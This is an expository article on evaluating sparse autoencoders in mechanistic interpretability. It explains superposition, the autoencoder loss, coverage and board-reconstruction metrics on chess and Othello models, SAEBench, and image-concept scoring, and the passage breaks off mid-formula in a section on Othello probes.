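# Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders Without Known Features: What Human-Concept Metrics Miss

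## What sparse autoencoders do and what ground truth would mean

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method in language processing alone.

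Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's output against the right answer. Instead, they check whether its features match concepts they can name, whether another language model can describe those features in words, or whether the method recovers known features from artificial data. Understanding what these checks miss requires knowing what a sparse autoencoder computes and what the right answer would look like.

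### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's current state is a list of numbers called activations. You can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses as a test case a small model of the board game Othello whose activations have 512 dimensions.

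It would be convenient if each dimension (each "neuron") stood for one thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that in large language models this seems to be rare, and that many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view a feature, meaning something that the model itself represents and uses, corresponds to a direction in the space, and the model represents several features at once by adding their directions together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". In symbols, the activation $x$ is

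$$x = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. For any one token, nearly all the $c_i$ are zero.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than 512 features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that was given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

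Overlapping directions like those in the pentagon work only when features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is a false 0.31, and the reading along each of the two far directions is −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, the same procedure gives zero for both and 0.31 for the inactive feature between them.

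The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a space with hundreds of dimensions can hold many more directions than dimensions with little overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and the average cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour was about 0.15, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 means identical directions.

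Sparse autoencoders start from this simple picture, but it is less certain how far real language models follow it. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what to generalise from their toy networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, then one would like to undo the sum: given only $x$, find the stock of directions and say which ones are present. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers $z$:

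$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit that is either off (zero) or on with some strength. The ReLU function does the switching off, by replacing negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. So the decoder's formula has the same shape as the sum above, with learned directions in place of the model's own. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small over a very large number of activations:

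$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of the active latents, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that this penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active. For example, with a single latent, $\lambda = 1$ and a true strength of 1, the loss is lowest when the latent's strength is one half.

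The loss rewards reconstructing the model's activations closely from a few latents. It doesn't refer to the model's features, but researchers hope that the latents that do this best will be the features the model uses. As Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, recovering a specified structure is a separate endpoint.

Before training, the researcher chooses the width, which is the number of latents in the dictionary, and the sparsity. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The researcher either tunes $\lambda$ until L0 reaches the intended value or fixes L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fix it with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the penalty term is unnecessary.

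L0 and width vary widely in practice. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests, describes an L0 between 20 and 200 as typical and evaluates dictionaries with widths from about 4,000 to about a million latents. Gao and colleagues used 16 million latents for GPT-4. The stated width can overstate the number of working latents, because some stop firing during training and never fire again. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

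We can't make these choices by minimizing reconstruction error, because it falls as we add latents and as we let more of them be active. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one latent active at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each but would be useless as an explanation. The choices matter because a wrong L0 can make latents mix several features.

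### The measures that researchers report

Two of the standard numbers grade the copy. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance of } x}$$

If the total variance is 100 and the average squared error is 20, the explained variance is 80%.

Loss recovered measures how well a language model predicts the next token when researchers replace its activations at one layer with the reconstructions. It is calculated from the language model's own loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. A score of 0% means the loss is the same as when the activations are replaced with zeros, and 100% means it is the same as the original model's. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with reconstructions is 3.4, then loss recovered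 is (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0), or 95%.

This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing out a layer damages the model so badly that almost any replacement does better. The 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2%, yet Gao and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The other tools rely on human concepts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no. Researchers train it on examples they have labelled, such as French and not French, then measure its accuracy as the share of new examples it classifies correctly. A probe can show that activations contain information about a concept, but someone has to think of the concept and label the examples first.

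Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a single latent detects a concept. Suppose a text contains 160 names of countries, and a latent fires on 100 tokens, 80 of which are country names. Precision (P) is the share of firings that are correct, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Recall (R) is the share of country names that the latent catches, 80 out of 160, or 0.50. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Here it is 0.62.

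### What an answer key would contain

All of these measures are substitutes for a comparison with ground truth. Full ground truth would consist of the list of feature directions (the $d_i$ in the first equation) and a record, for every input, of which features are active and how strongly (the $c_i$).

Artificial data has a known ground truth because researchers build the data from it. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with 16,384 feature directions. For each sample, the program chooses which features fire, under rules that imitate language: some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can fire only if a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". It then draws a strength for each active feature, about 34 on average, and adds up the directions, scaled by those strengths. The autoencoder receives only this sum. The researchers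 can then use cosine similarity to compare its directions with the originals, and F1 to compare its firings with the true ones.

No such record exists for a language model, because training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, without labeling the features that result. Researchers can collect as many values of $x$ as they like, but these give only the left-hand side of the equation, and more than one right-hand side may fit it. Board games are an in-between case. The rules of chess determine which piece stands where after each move, so researchers can check a latent against the board. But the board doesn't show how the model stores the position or what else it stores.

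Ground truth would answer two separate questions. The first is whether the learned latents are real or by-products of the training method. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that one cannot verify this without ground truth. The second is whether the dictionary has learned all the features in use. If a model has ten features and the dictionary has six latents, five might each match a different feature while the sixth blends two. Five of the six latents would then be real, but the dictionary would have found only half of the features.

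Even on artificial data, a sparse autoencoder can get perfect scores while missing most of the true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, builds a "perfect oracle" for the same data from the 4,096 most frequent true features. It scores the full 1.0 for both its directions and its firings, because both scores measure only the latents it has, not the 12,288 features it lacks.

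### What a list of concepts can and cannot register

When researchers don't know a model's true features, they often use a list of concepts that people have specified in advance. For chess, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues list every combination of piece and square (8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties), plus some strategic properties such as a pin. To compute coverage, they take the F1 score of the best-matching latent for each property and average these scores over the list. Each feature of the model falls into one of four cases.

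| | A latent in the dictionary matches the feature | No latent matches the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature is on the concept list** | The score rises. | The score falls, and the researcher can see which concept is missing. |
| **The feature is not on the concept list** | The score does not change. The latent looks the same as a meaningless one. | The score does not change, and nothing marks the gap. |

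The score depends only on the top row, because it is an average over the list and has no term for anything off the list. The bottom row might include something like the case Elhage and colleagues imagine, in which AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relies on some important chemical structure that no human yet understands. The people who design these scores acknowledge the limitation. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues call theirs "sensitive to researcher preconceptions", and Gao and colleagues say that their test, with 61 labelled tasks, relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

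The bottom row covers half of the cases, but it could hold a handful of the features or nearly all of them, and the score doesn't show which. The boundary between the rows is also less clear than the table suggests. Chanin gives the example of the concept "is the letter L", which a model might store as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. A concept can therefore be on the list without being a single feature of the model.

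### Three meanings of "true feature"

The phrase "true feature" turns up throughout this literature, and people use it for three different things.

A true feature can mean a concept that humans name. In this sense, "there is a knight on f3" is a true feature if people recognise it as a property of the chess position. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "feature" only for human-interpretable concepts that an autoencoder may capture, and call the learned units latents. Others, including Rajamanoharan and colleagues, use "feature" for the learned units, which makes papers hard to compare.

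A "true feature" can mean a factor that generates the data. The 16,384 directions in the artificial benchmark are true features only in this sense, because no network uses the activations to compute anything.

A feature can also mean a unit of the model's own computation. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* separates "features of the activations", which help to describe the statistics of a layer, from "features of the model", which the later layers use. Its example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. If the later layers use colour and shape separately, colour and shape are the model's features and "blue square" is not, even though a person can name it just as easily.

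## Scoring learned features against a list of human concepts

To score a dictionary against a list of human concepts, researchers need labelled examples of each concept. Labelling ordinary text is slow, and people disagree about the labels. Board game positions are easy to label because a short program can compute the position after any sequence of moves and label it for any precisely defined concept.

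### Two game models and a list of board properties

The board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues uses two small language models of the same design, with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. One learned Othello from 20 million games that a program generated by picking random legal moves. The other learned chess from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. Both models receive only the moves, as text (for chess, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), and never the rules or the board. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position of the pieces from its activations, so the activations must encode the position in some form.

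The researchers trained over 500 sparse autoencoders for each game, chess and Othello, on the activations after the sixth layer. Their concept lists consist of yes-or-no questions about the board. The main chess list has 768, one for each piece on each square, such as "is there a white knight on f3?" The Othello list has 128, one for each of the two kinds of disc on each of the 64 squares.

A separate list for chess strategy has twelve questions about the whole position, such as whether the player to move is in check, may still castle or has a fork (an attack on several major pieces at once). For each of the 64 squares, it also has one question about whether the opponent threatens the square and another about whether the player can legally move there. The researchers chose the questions based on their own knowledge of chess and earlier interpretability work on the chess program AlphaZero.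 They made no strategy list for Othello because the Othello model was trained only on random moves, which contain no strategy to learn.

The researchers score only positions where white is about to move, since the latents tend to track pieces relative to the player whose turn it is. They also leave out chess pieces that are still on their starting squares. This matters a lot because most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so one can guess much of the board from the move number alone. They checked this with an autoencoder for the chess model's first layer, where the activations contain very little information about the board. Its score for reconstructing the board was 0.01 without the pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 with them.

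### How coverage and board reconstruction work

A latent has a strength, while a board property is simply true or false. The researchers therefore turn each latent into a yes-or-no detector. They find the highest strength $f_i^{\max}$ that latent $i$ reaches in the data, and count the latent as on when its strength is above some fraction $t$ of that maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

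If a latent's highest strength is 20 and $t$ is 0.1, the latent counts as on when its strength is above 2. The researchers try ten values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9 and keep the best, which is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

With $G$ for the list and $g$ for one property on it, the formula for coverage is then

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Coverage is 1 only if every property on the list has a single latent that is on exactly when the property holds.

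Board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from all the latents together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find every pair of a latent and a property where the property holds at least 95% of the times that the latent is on (a precision of at least 0.95). On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds in a position if any latent paired with it is on, and that it doesn't hold otherwise. The score is the F1 between the predicted and actual boards, ignoring empty squares and averaged over positions. For example, if a position has 20 pieces to find and the rule places 16, of which 15 are right, then precision is 0.94, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.83.

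### Why coverage can be low when reconstruction is high

The best autoencoders for each game scored far higher than the best autoencoders for a control model with the same design but random weights, but lower than linear probes.

| | Autoencoder, random model | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
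| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(A table in the appendix of the same paper has lower chess figures for the trained model, 0.41 and 0.67, and doesn't explain the difference.)

The control shows that the scores come mostly from what the models learned, not from the text of the moves. The probes were trained with labels and the autoencoders weren't, so the probes predictably did better. But their results also show that nearly all the information about the board can easily be read from the activations. If it can't be recovered from an autoencoder's latents, the problem is in the autoencoder or in the rule for reading its latents.

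The large gap between coverage and reconstruction comes from latents that detect configurations of several pieces. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". Whenever this latent is on, there is a knight on f3, so it has high precision for that property. But its recall is low because it misses every position with a knight on f3 and no pawn on e4.

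Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 1,000 positions, and five latents each fire on a different 200 of them and never elsewhere. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the knight contributes an F1 of only 0.33 to coverage. Reconstruction can use all five latents, so it recovers the knight every time and scores 1. Low coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean the information is missing. The dictionary may have divided it differently from the list, and the list's division isn't obviously better, since a chess player might well prefer to think in configurations of pieces.

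Reconstruction can also score lower than the best single latent. For the strategy question "can the player to move give check?", the best latent has an F1 of 0.54 but reconstruction scores only 0.27, because few latents reach the 0.95 precision that the reconstruction rule requires. The researchers stress that a different rule for recovering the board could give quite different results.

The scores showed differences that the usual measures missed. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents. Both sizes did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the wider dictionaries had higher coverage and reconstruction. The researchers had expected the wider dictionaries to be better because they have more capacity, so they took the result as a sign that the new scores work. Comparisons of training methods also depended partly on whether they used the new scores or loss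 recovered. The researchers' own method gradually changes the sparsity penalty so that it comes closer to counting active latents. Autoencoders trained this way had lower loss recovered than gated autoencoders but similar coverage.

### Features that are not on the list

Coverage measures only how well the latents match the properties in $G$. A latent that perfectly captures a feature outside $G$ raises the score only if it also matches some property in $G$ better than every other latent does. Board reconstruction has the same limitation, since it compares only the predicted and actual boards.

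Suppose, as an invented example, that a list has four concepts and the best F1 scores for them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Coverage is the average of these scores, 2.2 / 4, or 0.55. If the model also uses six features that aren't on the list, coverage stays at 0.55 whether the dictionary matches all six perfectly or lacks them all. But the average over all ten features would be 8.2 / 10, or 0.82, if it matched them, and 2.2 / 10, or 0.22, if it lacked them and we counted each as 0.

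More generally, if $n$ listed concepts have an average of $C$ and $m$ unlisted features have an average of $U$, the average over everything is

$$\frac{nC + mU}{n + m}$$

For a real model, researchers know neither $m$ nor $U$, so they can't calculate the true average, however precisely they measure $C$ by scoring more games. If $m$ is much larger than $n$, the true average could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

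People chose the concepts on the list for being easy to name and easy to check, so the concepts aren't a random draw from the model's features. The list therefore can't be treated as a sample in the way that a pollster uses a thousand people to estimate the views of a country.

Coverage also leaves out most of the dictionary. It uses at most one latent per property, so with 768 properties and 4,096 latents, at least 3,328 latents are unused. Karvonen and colleagues report that many of the latents they found reflect "uninteresting, surface-level properties of the input", such as the presence of certain tokens. Others may match features that a chess player would find very interesting, but the score would be the same if all the unused latents were noise. The researchers warn that their list may omit relevant features and strategic concepts.

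### Probes for expected features in language models

No program can compute the full "position" of a piece of English text, so for language models researchers have to collect labelled examples one concept at a time. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with 61 yes-or-no datasets, on the reasoning that a good autoencoder should find features such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset they fitted a tiny classifier to each latent on its own, and recorded the lowest loss that any latent achieved:

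$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b} \; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y) \log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big) \big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the classifier learns. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If the classifier using the best latent always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, the loss is 0.11. If it does no better than a coin flip on a balanced dataset, the loss is 0.69.

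This test is coverage with a different way of measuring the match. Both involve searching the whole dictionary for the best latent for each concept. One difference is that Gao and colleagues use the latent's value before the encoder sets the weaker latents to zero. A latent can therefore do well on this test even if it would be off on many of the inputs, whereas it has to fire to do well on coverage.

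With GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, wider dictionaries generally scored better. Letting more latents be active improved scores up to a point, then worsened them. With GPT-4, scores improved as the autoencoder trained, even though its training loss uses no labels for concepts such as sentiment or French. This counts in favour of both sparse autoencoders and the test. However, Gao and colleagues describe the metric as "quite noisy" and suggest using more and better tasks.

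### SAEBench

A year later, Karvonen and colleagues combined several such tests in SAEBench and applied its eight metrics to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Most were for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. Two of the metrics, loss recovered and the autointerp score, need no list of concepts. For the autointerp score, a language model tries to predict when a latent fires, given a written description of it. The other six metrics start from concepts that someone chose.

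**Sparse probing** tests how well a few latents can classify a labelled concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks drawn from datasets of biographies (labelled by profession), product reviews, parliamentary speeches in different languages, code and news articles. For each task, the researchers pick the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a probe on those alone. They use one, two or five latents and focus on the results for one.

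The **feature absorption** metric uses the first letters of words. A latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S but not on the rest, where more specific latents fire instead. The metric measures how much of the first-letter information these other latents carry.

The remaining four metrics involve changing the latents and measuring the effect. **RAVEL** (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether one can change a single fact about something without changing the others. For example, the test replaces some of the latents for the token "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", and the language model continues running with the changed activation. Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts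 stay the same.

**Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it relies partly on gender. They then find the latents most relevant to gender, set a small number of them (usually 20) to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

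$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after this change, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe that learned profession directly. If accuracy goes from 60% to 81% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6.

**Targeted probe perturbation** extends this to datasets with many classes. It trains a probe for each class, sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero, and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the average accuracy loss for the targeted class minus the average loss for the other classes. If zeroing the "attorney" latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 3, the difference is 17 points.

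**Unlearning** tests whether researchers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They find latents that fire often on texts about hazardous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and set those latents to negative values whenever they fire. The result is good if the model gets many more biology questions wrong but keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects such as US history.

These four metrics are more demanding than coverage for the concepts they test. A latent can match a label because the two tend to occur together, but such a latent is less likely to change one fact about Paris while leaving the rest intact. However, testing more ways of changing the model's behaviour doesn't add concepts to the list. Sparse probing with one latent for each of 35 tasks uses at most 35 of a dictionary's 65,000 latents, or about 0.05%. Karvonen and colleagues say that their labelled concepts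 are a small subset of those in a language model, and that these metrics examine only a fraction of the latents.

In the post announcing the suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues say they use many metrics because a model's internal features have no labels and no single metric is good enough. They don't combine the results into one number because the best autoencoder depends on the task. Their results support this. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did best on five of the eight metrics at typical values of L0, though they were somewhat worse at reconstruction. For most other types, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and the autointerp score. But it also made absorption worse and spurious correlation removal less effective, whereas wider dictionaries score better on the chess list.

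Comparisons across language models are harder still. The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders at removing spurious correlations did not appear with Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model is too small to represent things like professions well. In another test, they compared autoencoders for a trained and a randomly initialised version of a larger Pythia model. The trained version did better on most metrics, but the random one had the higher score for targeted probe perturbation. They put this down to the fact that probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy, which makes the comparison misleading. That is plausible, though it also means that one can't read the score as an absolute measure of how well a dictionary separates concepts. (Chanin's audit of the suite, on data with known features, goes into how reliable the metrics are.)

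### Human annotations of images

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn an image into a list of numbers. The concepts come from two existing collections of photographs. One is labelled with 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and the other with 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

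They begin with the best F1 of any single latent, as in the chess study, and then allow up to three latents per concept. Suppose that 100 photographs show a bird with a striped breast. The procedure picks the latent that best matches the label, say one that fires on 60 of these photographs. It sets those 60 aside, picks the latent that best matches the remaining 40, and counts the striped breast as present if either latent fires. It stops early if another latent wouldn't raise the F1. This gave better matches than single latents did for all four types of autoencoder they tried. As with the knight on f3, dictionaries often spread one human concept over several latents.

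Klotz and colleagues also found that untrained autoencoders with random weights got higher matching scores as they got wider, because the score takes the best match and more latents make a good match by chance more likely. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder from that of a trained one of the same width. The chess study did not make this correction when it compared 4,096 latents with 8,192, so chance may account for part of the wider dictionaries' advantage.

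Even a good match can be misleading. For the concept "sports ball", one of the matched latents had four photographs as its strongest examples, all of them to do with tennis, and one of these had no ball in it. The latent seems to detect tennis. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for instance the same bird with a solid and then a spotted breast, or the same street with and without a car. After checking and discarding failed edits they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score for these is

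$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute are on, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" latents come on in 40% of the pairs and the "solid" latents go off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3), or 0.7.

The two kinds of score usually agreed for birds. With TopK autoencoders for CLIP, however, matching scores kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The latents in wider dictionaries fitted the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. I would be cautious about that advice, because a wider dictionary might use its extra latents for things that no annotator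 labelled, which neither score would measure.

The labels also make low scores hard to interpret. For "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest examples counted as errors because the birds were orange underneath, not on top. For "striped breast", at least one photograph clearly showed stripes but had the wrong label. For "purple underparts", which is very rare in the collection, none of the four examples showed the attribute. A low score can therefore mean that the autoencoder missed a concept, that it learned a broader one, or that an annotator made a mistake.

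Klotz and colleagues don't settle what the latents matching nothing on the list represent. They suspect that some capture low-level or background properties that no annotation covers but that are still important to the model's representation.

### What a failure on the list can show

The argument for these metrics is that a list of human concepts can show that a dictionary is incomplete. A single missing feature is enough to disprove the claim that the dictionary contains all of a model's features. Finding features that are on the list can't prove that claim, however many are found.

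Scoring learned features against a human concept works only if the model represents that concept and the score is clearly different from what one would get without any learning. Karvonen and colleagues' results for individual chess properties show why both conditions matter. The last two columns give the F1 of the best latent.

| Property | Linear probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Best latent, random model |
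|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The 0.96 for the queen is weak evidence of success, because a model with random weights gets 0.93. Some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation, so a latent can match them without any knowledge of the board. The 0.54 for giving check is weak evidence too, because a latent that was always on would get 0.52 if a check were available in about 35% of positions.

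For the fork, however, both the best latent and the probe do badly. The researchers say it would take further experiments to find out whether the model represents forks at all, so the latent's poor result shouldn't count against the dictionary.

In the remaining cases, such as giving check and the squares that the player can move to, a probe does well but the best latent does not. The information is in the activations, but no single latent captures it. The dictionary may have lost the information or spread it over several latents, and allowing combinations of latents helps to tell which. Apollo Research's example of the blue square raises a third possibility, that the probe may be reading a concept which the later layers never use as a unit, in which case a good dictionary shouldn't have a latent for it.

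That objection applies less to the positions of the pieces, because the chess model could hardly predict legal moves 99.8% of the time without tracking them. Single latents capture the positions poorly, scoring 0.48, while combinations of latents score 0.85. The probe scores 0.98, so the activations contain more information about the positions than the combinations recovered. Some of the remaining gap may come from the strict precision rule, but Karvonen and colleagues take it as a sign that the autoencoders don't capture all the information in the model's activations. They could measure this gap only because they had a list of concepts to check against.

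## Features a model uses that no one thought to list

People who write a concept list have to guess which properties a model represents and how it divides them up. They can pick the right subject but describe it in the wrong terms, or leave out a feature because nobody has thought of it. Researchers have found examples of both in models that play board games.

### "Black" and "white" in the Othello model

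Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built the Othello model that Karvonen and colleagues later used to score dictionaries. To test whether a model that receives only moves forms an internal representation of the board, Li's team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong in a copy of the network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of processing, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

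In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same Othello model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Since the players take turns, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

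| Type of probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The colour of a disc depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if $ms = 1$ and white if $ms = -1$. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of $m$ and $s$, so it would need weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold $k$ such that $am + bs$ is above $k$ for black discs and below $k$ for white ones.

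For black discs, $m$ and $s$ are equal, so both $a + b$ and $-(a + b)$ must be above $k$, which is possible only if $k$ is negative. For white discs, $m$ and $s$ have opposite signs, so both $a - b$ and $-(a - b)$ must be below $k$, which is possible only if $k$ is positive. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can tell the colors apart because it can in effect multiply $m$ by $s$.

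A probe could get the 75% in the table without learning anything about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and "empty" means the same under both sets of labels. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76% of the time (0.53 + 0.47/2). *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar point with a baseline that is given who placed each disc but not which discs have changed colour since. With black and white labels, this baseline gets 80% of squares right and the linear probe gets 74%. With "mine" and "theirs", the baseline gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%.

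The wrong labels would cause the same trouble when scoring a dictionary. Suppose a latent fires exactly when square D3 holds a disc that belongs to the player about to move, and the list contains "black disc on D3". If colours and turns are evenly mixed, half of the latent's firings are on black discs and it fires on half of the black discs, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A cruder latent that fires whenever D3 is occupied has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The coverage score would therefore be based on the cruder latent, and the latent that matches the model's own feature would not affect it. The feature would seem to be missing from the dictionary to a researcher looking at the score.

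Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by scoring only positions with white to move, but doing so requires knowing that the missing information is whose turn it is. For a feature of a language model, nobody may know what information is missing.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the directions they found. They altered the activations to change one disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the alteration to the activations.

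### Later additions to the Othello list

Later papers have supported the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classify 90.8% of squares correctly at the first layer and 99.5% at the last. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trains models from seven families on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and presents further evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

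However, "mine" and "yours" may not be the whole story either. The linear probes use a separate direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, or 192 in total, and nothing connects the direction for D3 with the one for D4. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds these directions from shared parts. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and converts the model's activation into a matrix $B$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

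$$r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

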